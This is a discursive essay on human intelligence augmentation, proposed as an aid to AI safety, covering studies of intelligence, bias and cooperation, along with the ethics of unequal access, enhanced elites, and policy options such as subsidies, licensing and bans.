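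Benson-Tilsen replied that strategic competence probably requires high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. He thinks the same is true of philosophical insight, deep empathy and the ability to organise large groups. In his view, greater intelligence lets people who have the other traits achieve much more, while for people who lack them it is an inefficient substitute. For example, a clever person with no natural feel for other people can learn to understand them, but has to work very hard at it.

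If Benson-Tilsen is right, today's record is about what one would expect. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has the other traits, regardless of IQ. Of the roughly 2,300 people with IQs above 175, probably none would have them. If augmentation produced a million people at that level, about 100 would. This could be a huge gain for alignment, but Benson-Tilsen can't say how many of the other 999,900 would choose to build AI. He concludes that people should also learn how to encourage the other traits, through better upbringing or perhaps through genetics.

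### Intelligence and bias

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many common errors of judgement had no correlation with cognitive ability. One was the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with something because they have already paid for it. Another was the framing effect. Bostrom and Ord describe a famous example, in which people choose between two ways of fighting a disease that threatens 600 lives. 72% choose the safe option when told it "saves 200", but only 22% choose it when told that "400 will die".

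The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* explains that many of these errors are unrelated to intelligence in between-subjects designs, where each person sees only one version of the question. Participants can't compare the two versions and notice the trick. In real decisions, people usually see only one version too.

Stanovich and West found that higher ability did help people avoid some errors. More able people were less prone to belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true, and to denominator neglect, such as preferring 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 because 8 is more than 1. Intelligence may help most when a person already knows there is a problem to work through.

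The most important error for alignment is probably myside bias, the habit of judging evidence and arguments in a way that favours one's existing opinion. Stanovich and his co-authors (2013) reviewed the research and found that the size of this bias has very little relation to intelligence. In one task, people listed more arguments for their own position than against it, and the more intelligent participants were just as one-sided as the rest.

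This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's hope that augmented researchers would notice when they were rationalising. A researcher who has spent ten years on a plan for aligning superintelligence will want it to work. The evidence suggests that making the researcher smarter would improve the plan more than it would improve their judgement of it. Critics who aren't committed to the plan could supply some of the missing judgement, and they would do it better if they were smarter too.

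### Intelligence and cooperation

A halt to AI development depends on rivals resisting a short-term gain, so it matters whether smarter people cooperate more. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) reports that they do under some conditions. The experimenters gave British university students a reasoning test, split them into higher- and lower-scoring groups without telling them why, and had them play games for money within their group.

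The main game was the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each earns 48 points, and if both defect, each earns 25. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other player 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner; otherwise everyone got a new partner. Someone who betrays a cooperative partner gains 2 points in that round. But if the partner defects from then on, the betrayer earns 23 points less in each later round, of which there are three on average.

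The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the higher-scoring groups were cooperating 80–90% of the time and the lower-scoring groups about 40%. Both gave similar answers when Proto and colleagues asked whether cooperating felt right or made them feel nice, so kindness doesn't seem to explain the gap. Lower-scoring players were more likely to defect right after a round in which both players had cooperated. The experimenters think these players lost track of their strategy when a quick gain was available. In games that offered no quick gain, the groups cooperated equally well.

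The gap also mostly disappeared when the chance of another round fell to 50%, because cooperation was low in both groups except in one higher-scoring session. Intelligent players cooperated because it benefited them, and did so less when they expected the relationship to be short.

An AI treaty could resemble a repeated game or a one-off game. If countries expect to monitor and trade with one another for decades, smarter negotiators might be better at avoiding foolish betrayals. But smarter leaders would also understand that the first country to build superintelligence might put itself beyond retaliation, which would end the game.

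Augmented people would also have to cooperate with everyone else. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, compared groups separated by intelligence with mixed groups in an experiment with 214 people. Overall cooperation was higher in the mixed groups, where lower-scoring players learned to cooperate from higher-scoring ones and earned more. Higher-scoring players earned less than they did among themselves, became harsher, and were slower to forgive a partner who had defected. The paper explains this with a model in which harsh strategies pay better when other players make more mistakes.

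In those experiments, nobody knew how intelligent their partner was. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024), revealing this reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more able players trusted less able partners less. In another game, where players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the more able players tried to force their own preference when the difference in payoffs was small and gave way when it was large. This study may be the closest to the situation of augmented people, since many of them would know they were augmented, and others would know it too.

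### Enhancing moral character first

If intelligence doesn't reliably bring good judgement or goodwill, one response is to improve those first. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued for something close to this in 2008. Science keeps making weapons of mass destruction easier to build, so fewer people are needed to cause a catastrophe. Smarter people would speed up that science, and even if nearly all of them were decent, a tiny malicious minority could do enormous harm. Persson and Savulescu took this as a reason against cognitive enhancement unless it came with moral enhancement, meaning biological treatments that make people more altruistic and fair. They thought such treatments were possible in principle but probably a long way off. They also accepted that there were reasons for cognitive enhancement, and did not try to decide which side was stronger.

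In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese discuss the philosopher John Harris's objection that postponing cognitive enhancement would delay research that saves lives. They add that it would also delay moral enhancement, because discovering how to make people more moral is a hard scientific problem that smarter researchers would help with.

The argument applies only partly to AI. A terrorist with a virus means to kill people, but most people who might build a dangerous superintelligence believe they are helping. More altruism could make them work harder on the project. They would need more caution and a willingness to hear that their plan is wrong.

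One reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay wished for a "wisdom quotient" that parents and researchers could aim to raise, as they do with IQ. No such test exists, and until one does, genetic methods will favour the abilities that psychologists can already measure. The reader thought it would take too long to collect enough data to base an enhancement method on such a test. Benson-Tilsen would like to work out how to measure wisdom, and he thinks better ideas and a better culture can also increase it.

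### Beyond the measured range

The experiments on cooperation and bias all involved people of fairly ordinary intelligence. In the 2022 study, Proto and colleagues report IQs of 76–106 for the lower-scoring players and 102–127 for the higher-scoring ones. The top of that range is less than 2 standard deviations above average, while Benson-Tilsen is aiming for 7.

Samples of students understate correlations with intelligence, because students differ less in intelligence than the whole population. If students' IQs had an SD of 10 points instead of 15, a true correlation of 0.30 would show up as about 0.21. This effect can shrink a correlation but can't remove it, so it doesn't explain away the results on myside bias.

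If a weak correlation of 0.1 between intelligence and some form of good judgement continued as far as +7 SD, people with that level of intelligence would average 0.7 SD above normal on that judgement, or about the 76th percentile. That would be a welcome but small improvement next to the huge increase in their problem-solving ability, so Benson-Tilsen would be right to fear people who are more capable without being much wiser.

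The correlation might also not hold for augmented people. Families and schools that raise children's test scores may also teach them to be careful, and a child who got the same score through gene editing might not learn the same habits. Proto and colleagues sorted people by intelligence but did not change anyone's, so their experiments can't rule this out. Their explanation gives some reason to expect a causal effect, since people who keep better track of a plan should make fewer accidental betrayals. But the higher-scoring groups already cooperated 80–90% of the time, which left little room for smarter people to cooperate more.

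## Who would get the enhancement, and who could lose by it

Even if augmentation made the world safer, some people could lose by it. Rich families might get it first and pass the advantage to their descendants. People who would rather refuse might feel they had to accept, and a small enhanced group might gain power over everyone else. A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse.

### Who can buy it now

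Embryo screening is the only genetic method on sale. Nucleus charged $5,999 when it launched its service in June 2025, and in December the Guardian reported that a rival company, Herasight, charged $50,000. A November 2026 podcast episode about Herasight's service was titled *The $25,000 Embryo Audit*, so the price may have halved in a year. Customers also need IVF, which usually costs $15,000 to $25,000 a cycle in the United States. Only about 1 in 40 American babies comes from IVF, and most of the parents use it because they have trouble conceiving. D'Agostino notes in *Optimized Offspring* (2026) that some families can already pay for a possible genetic edge while others can't.

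Choosing among ten embryos may add only about 4 IQ points, or roughly $6,000 a point for a $25,000 service. Some customers care more about health. In *Embryo selection and economic discounting*, Metacelsus (2026) compares disease risks among embryos that he and his wife may use. He points out that a boy born in 2027 with a high risk of heart disease probably won't fall ill until middle age, when treatment may be very different. A genetic advantage can therefore shrink if everyone else gets better medicine.

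Brain implants are still medical devices, and nobody knows what one for healthy people would cost. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Neuralink's projections for investors assumed $50,000 per operation. In March 2025, the Chinese province of Hubei set a public price of 6,552 yuan, about $900, for implanting a brain-computer interface, which covers the surgery but not the device.

### Unequal access

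In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) describes the fear that humanity would divide into two classes, the enhanced and the "merely natural", which might eventually become subspecies. Fukuyama (2004) expects in *Transhumanism* that the problem would be worst for the poorest countries, whose citizens probably couldn't get the technology at all.

The usual reply is that governments should provide the technology to everyone, as they do schooling. *Human Genetic Enhancements* (Bostrom, 2003) proposes considering subsidies for basic enhancements that help a child but that some parents can't afford. Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler go further in a book on genetics and justice that Sandel discusses. They argue that the old eugenics was wrong because it placed its burdens on the weak and the poor, whom governments sterilised and segregated. They think a society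 that distributed the benefits and burdens of genetic improvement fairly would do nothing wrong, and might even have a duty to pursue it.

Sandel agrees that subsidies could deal with unfair access. He also thinks natural talent is already unequal, so enhancement would be no less fair than nature if it were safe and open to all. He objects instead that if parents chose their children's talents, the successful might feel they owed nothing to anyone else, since people help the unlucky partly because they see their own talents as luck.

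Sandel fears that genetic control would weaken sympathy, much as genetic testing could undermine insurance. Suppose 10 people in a group of 100 will each need $10,000 of treatment, and nobody knows which 10. Everyone can insure for $1,000. If a genetic test identifies the 10, the other 90 have no reason to stay insured, and the premium for those who remain rises to $10,000. Crooked Timber's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), a discussion of Sandel's argument, adds that people would come to regard another person's lack of talent as somebody's responsibility. It gives the example of Down syndrome, which many people in rich countries now see as the result of a parent's choice.

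This is a real danger, but it doesn't follow that enhanced people would deserve their success. A child who got good genes from a clinic did no more to earn them than a child who got them by chance. The argument for sharing still holds, though people may find it easier to ignore.

Subsidies also can't make embryo selection work equally well for everyone, because scores for IQ are less accurate outside European populations. If a score explained a quarter as much of the variation in one group as in another, it would be half as accurate, and the gain would be half as large. Free screening would then add 4 IQ points for children in one group and 2 for children in the other. To fix this, researchers would need to collect much more data from the neglected groups before governments started paying for screening.

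### When other people's gains help you

A positional good is something whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it. Sandel's example is height. If some parents make their children taller, other children become shorter relative to the norm, and their parents may seek treatment too. If they all do, every family pays for treatment but hardly any child stands out for height.

Some of the benefits of intelligence come from being smarter than other people. If all the applicants to a university with 1,000 places get smarter, it still has only 1,000 places. But a smarter applicant may later develop a vaccine, which helps people who didn't get in.

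To separate these effects in a simple model, suppose a person's welfare rises by *a* for each point of their own intelligence, *b* for each point of their society's average, and *c* for each point by which they exceed that average.

- Someone who gains a point alone is better off by *a* + *c*.
- If everyone gains a point, each person is better off by *a* + *b*, because nobody's relative position changes.
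- Someone who gains nothing while the average rises by a point is better off by *b* − *c*.

People without the enhancement therefore benefit from other people's gains if *b* is larger than *c*, and lose if *b* is smaller. For height, *b* is close to zero. *A Transhumanist Perspective on Genetic Enhancements*, a mailing-list discussion of Bostrom's ideas, quotes a draft in which he gives health and intelligence as examples of enhancements that benefit both the person who has them and everyone else.

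The economic evidence mostly supports him. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and consumers got most of the rest. In a study of 50 countries, Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann found that countries scoring 1 SD higher on international school tests grew about 2 percentage points faster each year. On that estimate, a gain of 0.5 SD would make a country about 49% richer after 40 years than it would have been without the gain (1.01^40). For comparison, Hanushek and other colleagues found that workers whose numeracy was 1 SD higher earned about 18% more, so a gain of 0.5 SD would raise an individual's earnings by roughly 9%.

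The comparison between countries probably overstates the effect of intelligence, since well-governed countries tend to have both better schools and faster growth. School tests also measure what children have learned, not only how well they think. But even if only half of the association were causal, the national gain after 40 years would be about 22%, still more than twice the individual gain.

Evidence from small groups is less consistent. Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in 2010 that a group's performance across varied tasks was only weakly related to its members' average intelligence, while Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found in 2017 that the two were strongly related. In the experiments by Proto and colleagues, lower-scoring players earned more when they played with higher-scoring ones.

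So *b* is probably larger than *c* for society as a whole, but not in every part of life. Smarter neighbours might give someone better medicine but make it harder for them to get the job they want. Preventing a catastrophe from AI is the clearest case of a shared benefit, because it would save people whether or not they had used augmentation.

### Enhanced families

The Hastings Center's *Do We Have a Moral Obligation to Genetically Enhance our Children* describes the fear of a "genobility", in which enhanced children earn more and can therefore buy better enhancements for their own children.

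How fast this happened would depend a lot on whom they married. A child gets half of each parent's DNA, so if one parent carries a genetic gain of 30 IQ points and the other has none, their children inherit an average gain of 15. The table assumes that gains add up, that children grow up in similar conditions, and that a method giving 30 points keeps working each time a family uses it.

| What the family does | Child's gain | Grandchild's gain | Great-grandchild's gain |
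|---|---|---|---|
| Buys once, then marries unenhanced people | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Buys once, then marries people with the same gain | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Buys every generation, marries unenhanced people | 30 | 45 | 52.5 |
| Buys every generation, marries people who do the same | 30 | 60 | 90 |

The advantage from buying enhancement once shrinks quickly in families that marry into the general population. A hereditary class would form only if enhanced people kept marrying one another, kept buying enhancement, or both. Unfortunately, educated and wealthy people already tend to marry each other. The last row of the table is probably too high, because a family that already has most of the helpful variants has fewer left to gain.

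Present embryo selection adds 4 IQ points each time it is used. A family that bought it in every generation and married outsiders would never get more than 8 points ahead on average, and inherited money would probably matter more. The fear of a genetic aristocracy applies mainly to the strong methods that the augmentation plan needs.

### People who would rather refuse

Fukuyama asks whether anyone can risk not following once some people move ahead. Even without coercion, a parent who dislikes embryo screening may use it to keep a child from falling behind, just as parents pay for tutors they wish nobody used. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that companies such as Herasight add to this pressure by encouraging parents to help their children compete from the very start.

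A survey published in *Science* in 2023 gives some evidence for this. Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked Americans to imagine that they were already having IVF and could use free screening to improve a child's chance of attending a top-100 college. About 38% said they were more likely than not to use it. People were more willing when told that 90% of others in their position would use it than when told that 10% would. The effect would presumably be stronger for parents who saw enhanced children in their own child's class.

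In *The principle of genomic liberty*, Benson-Tilsen proposes that parents should have a very strong right not to intervene in their child's genes. He would protect this right even if other people came to find it abhorrent that parents hadn't prevented a serious disease. He isn't sure whether to make one exception, for conditions that would leave a child permanently unable to tell anyone that they were suffering.

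Such a right would stop a government from forcing parents to use the technology, but it wouldn't stop pressure from employers or ambitious neighbours. Protecting people who refuse would also require good schools, jobs and medical care for the unenhanced, so that refusing didn't put their children at too great a disadvantage.

#### Yesterday's children

Even children whose parents accepted enhancement could fall behind. Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's Child*, imagines that genetic enhancements improve every few years, so a child conceived in 2035 would have better ones than a child conceived in 2030. An adult could perhaps replace an old brain implant, but nobody can go back and edit the embryo they grew from.

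Sparrow expects employers to prefer each new group of enhanced young adults to the one before. Parents might regret not having waited, and the year a person was enhanced could determine their place in a new kind of class system. Unenhanced people would fall behind too, even if only a few others used the technology. Sparrow had called this competition an "enhanced rat race" in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015).

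Equal access to enhancement would not prevent inequality between age groups. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* distinguishes this kind of inequality, which Sparrow describes, from inequality that comes from privilege. If a government gave every child born in 2035 the same free enhancement, and every child born in 2040 a better one, rich and poor children of the same age would be equal, but the older children would have the worse enhancement.

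Owen Schaefer replies in *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* that progress will be too slow for this. Researchers can't tell whether an edit has worked until the child grows up, so they could hardly show within five years that a new enhancement was better than the last. Enhancements would also involve trade-offs, as with the gene change that He Jiankui hoped would protect two girls from HIV, which may make people more vulnerable to West Nile virus. Schaefer therefore doubts that society could rank everyone's enhancements on a single scale.

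Sparrow accepts that slow progress would make the problem much milder, and he is sceptical of rapid progress. But Schaefer's reply offers little reassurance to people who want augmentation in time to deal with AI, because they hope he is wrong about the pace. They want large gains, and a cautious programme would increase the gains in steps from one generation to the next. Someone born with a gain of 2 SDs might be 25 when the first children with a gain of 4 SDs were born. By their mid-forties, the older person could be competing with them for jobs.

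#### Employers and brain data

Implants raise similar problems. Owners could upgrade them, but only with the maker's help and possibly another operation. When the American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, more than 350 people were left with devices they could no longer get repaired or improved.

An interface could also reveal information about its user's brain to an employer or a company. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, the first global standard on the subject. It advises against non-medical use in children, whose brains are still developing, and warns against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity. It also calls for explicit consent and affordable access. The recommendation isn't legally binding, so workers' protection depends on national law.

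Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. By the end of 2025, Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut had given neural data special protection under their privacy laws. These rules limit what companies can do with the data, but they don't generally stop an employer from preferring applicants who have a brain implant.

When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2021 about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information faster and more accurately, 56% thought widespread use would be bad for society and 13% thought it would be good. A majority also expected the chips to widen the gap between rich and poor.

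### The same number of exceptional minds

The effect on power depends on both how many exceptional people a society produces and how it distributes the gains. A weak method that gives everyone 0.5 SD would make people above +4 SD (an IQ of 160) about 7 times as common. A stronger method that gives 2 SD to a random 1% of people and nothing to anyone else would make them about 8 times as common.

| In a world of 8 billion | No augmentation | Everyone gains 0.5 SD | 1% gain 2 SDs |
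|---|---|---|---|
| People above +4 SD | 250,000 | 1.9 million | 2.1 million |
| Compared with today | 1 | 7.3 times | 8.2 times |
| Share who belong to that 1% | 1% | 1% | 88% |

The calculation for the last column is 0.99 + 0.01 × (0.02275 / 0.0000317) ≈ 8.2. The first term represents the unenhanced 99% and the second the enhanced 1%. About 1 in 44 enhanced people passes +4 SD, compared with about 1 in 32,000 unenhanced people.

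With the second method, nearly nine in ten of the people capable of solving alignment belong to one small group, which might not matter to someone who only wanted more such people. In practice, the group wouldn't be random. One per cent of the world is 80 million people, a little less than the population of Germany. If they all lived in one country, that country would have most of the world's exceptional scientists and most of its exceptional weapons designers.

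Fukuyama asks what rights enhanced people would claim over those left behind. He thinks political equality rests on a belief that all humans share an essence that matters far more than differences in intelligence, and that enhancement threatens this belief by changing the essence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, compares his worry to an *X-Men*-style fantasy. Buchanan's reply is more careful. He has argued that full moral status has a threshold, which anyone who can understand and respond to moral reasons meets. Being better at this doesn't give a person more moral status, just as having an IQ of 160 rather than 80 doesn't currently give a person more votes.

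Buchanan's argument gives enhanced people a good reason not to claim special rights, but they may ignore it. Many groups in history have denied rights to people who were at least as smart as they were.

### A chosen team or open access

The safety plan makes this problem harder. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes a small, carefully chosen team, which seems quicker to create than a large augmented public. The team's organisers wouldn't have to wait for thousands of parents to choose the method, or for enough of the children to take an interest in alignment.

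In an earlier example, 10,000 augmented children produced only 10 alignment researchers, because 99 in 100 of the suitable ones chose other work. If all the suitable children joined the project, 100 children would be enough to produce the same 10. But somebody would have to persuade or pressure them to join, perhaps from early childhood. A project that created children for a particular job would do what critics of enhancement most fear, and the children might grow up loyal mainly to the people who ran it.

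A team of augmented adults would avoid that problem because they could volunteer. But they could still seize power, and a small team would have an unusually good opportunity to do so if no one else understood how to build a superintelligence.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen argues that restricting access would be impractical and wrong. He sees a strong moral reason to share something so useful, and a political one, because people who were refused it would have good grounds for anger. Genetic methods would be especially hard to reserve for a safety team because they have many uses. Parents already screen embryos to avoid disease, so society has a legitimate interest in who can use better versions. He doesn't insist that inventors share a method with everyone immediately, and he accepts that it may be expensive at first, before access becomes equal.

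The danger could be greatest at that early stage. If the method cost a lot for its first ten years, the oldest augmented people would all come from families or governments that could pay, and they would reach positions of influence before anyone else caught up. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen relies on the majority to restrain wrongdoers, but during those years that majority would not yet have the same abilities.

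A society could combine the two proposals by opening access to augmentation while restricting who may work on superintelligence. Countries do something similar with nuclear weapons, letting anyone study physics but requiring a security clearance to work on a warhead. Augmented people outside the superintelligence project could check its work and warn others if it went wrong. The drawback is that the halt on AI would have to last longer, until enough outsiders could understand what the project was doing.

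### Subsidies, licences and bans

| Remedy | Unequal access | Pressure to take part | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for poorer parents | Smaller | Greater | Smaller |
| Free public provision | Smallest | Greatest | Smaller among families, but the state gains influence |
| Licensed clinics | Depends on the price | Little change | Easier to monitor |
| A national ban | Greater if the rich travel | Smaller at home | Could grow if the rich or other countries go ahead |

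In the model above, parents compare the price with *a* + *c*, the benefit to their own child, whereas society's total gain is *a* + *b*. If *b* is larger than *c*, too few parents will buy the enhancement and a subsidy makes sense. If *c* is larger, as with height, too many will buy it. Sandel suggests a government could then tax the buyers and compensate people who become relatively shorter.

Providing IVF and embryo screening free to everyone would be expensive but not unthinkable. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year. At $20,000 for IVF and $6,000 for screening, one attempt per baby would cost about $94 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what the country spends on public schools. Clinics would have to perform at least eight times as many IVF cycles as they do now. Millions of women who could conceive naturally would have to accept hormone injections and a minor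 operation, and it is unclear whether that many would want to. If every child gained 4 points, people above +4 SD would eventually become about 3 times as common, which is a surprisingly large effect for such a weak method.

Public provision also gives officials a say in which traits count as improvements. Bostrom points out that the worst abuses of the old eugenics happened because states interfered with parents' choices, and he opposes making enhancement compulsory in the foreseeable future. He would still outlaw changes that are too risky or meant to harm a child. It might be safest for a government to pay for a service without setting targets for how many people use it.

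Licensing would let regulators keep records, check companies' claims and follow the children's health. It works less well when one test has several uses. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026), Nucleus offers screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predictions of traits, including intelligence. A regulator that allows the disease screening has to find a way to stop the trait predictions, even though both come from the same DNA data.

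British couples have shown how hard it is to enforce limits on embryo selection. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some were using data-protection law to get their embryos' genetic data from clinics, then sending it to Herasight in the United States for predictions of IQ and other traits. British clinics may not choose embryos on that basis, but parents who have seen the predictions can still ask for a particular embryo, so they don't need to travel abroad.

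Buchanan has suggested a different use of licensing, for inventions that spread too slowly. With the philosopher Robert Keohane and others, he proposed an international institute that would reward companies for making useful innovations widely available. As a last resort, the institute could authorise others to produce an invention, with compensation for the patent holder. This could help with an expensive drug or device, but a clinic without the skill to use a genetic method would need training as well as permission.

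Center for Genetics and Society's *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* argues for keeping germline modification off-limits, partly because it could create inequality and discrimination. It notes that more than 40 countries formally prohibit the practice. A ban protects people who want to refuse enhancement, as long as few of their neighbours break it. Benson-Tilsen opposes most bans on parents' genetic choices, but his principle allows exceptions for traits far outside the human range and for large untested changes. A government could probably use those exceptions to forbid his own goal of +7 SD, at least until there was good evidence that it was safe.

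In a discussion of the principle, one reader expected a long period of unequal access and thought it would be socially corrosive. Benson-Tilsen answered that using force to prevent most uses of the technology would be worse, though he didn't claim that unequal access was good. He admitted that he had mainly thought about inequality within one country.

A national ban could prevent most enhancement but give the very rich a much larger share of what remained, because they could travel abroad for it. Suppose the richest 10% of families could afford a method at home that adds 2 SDs, only the richest 1% could afford to get it abroad after a ban, and wealth is unrelated to children's starting ability. Without the ban, people above +4 SD would become about 73 times as common as they are without enhancement, and about 10% of them would come from the richest 1% of families. With the ban, they would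 become only about 8 times as common, but 88% of them would come from those families.
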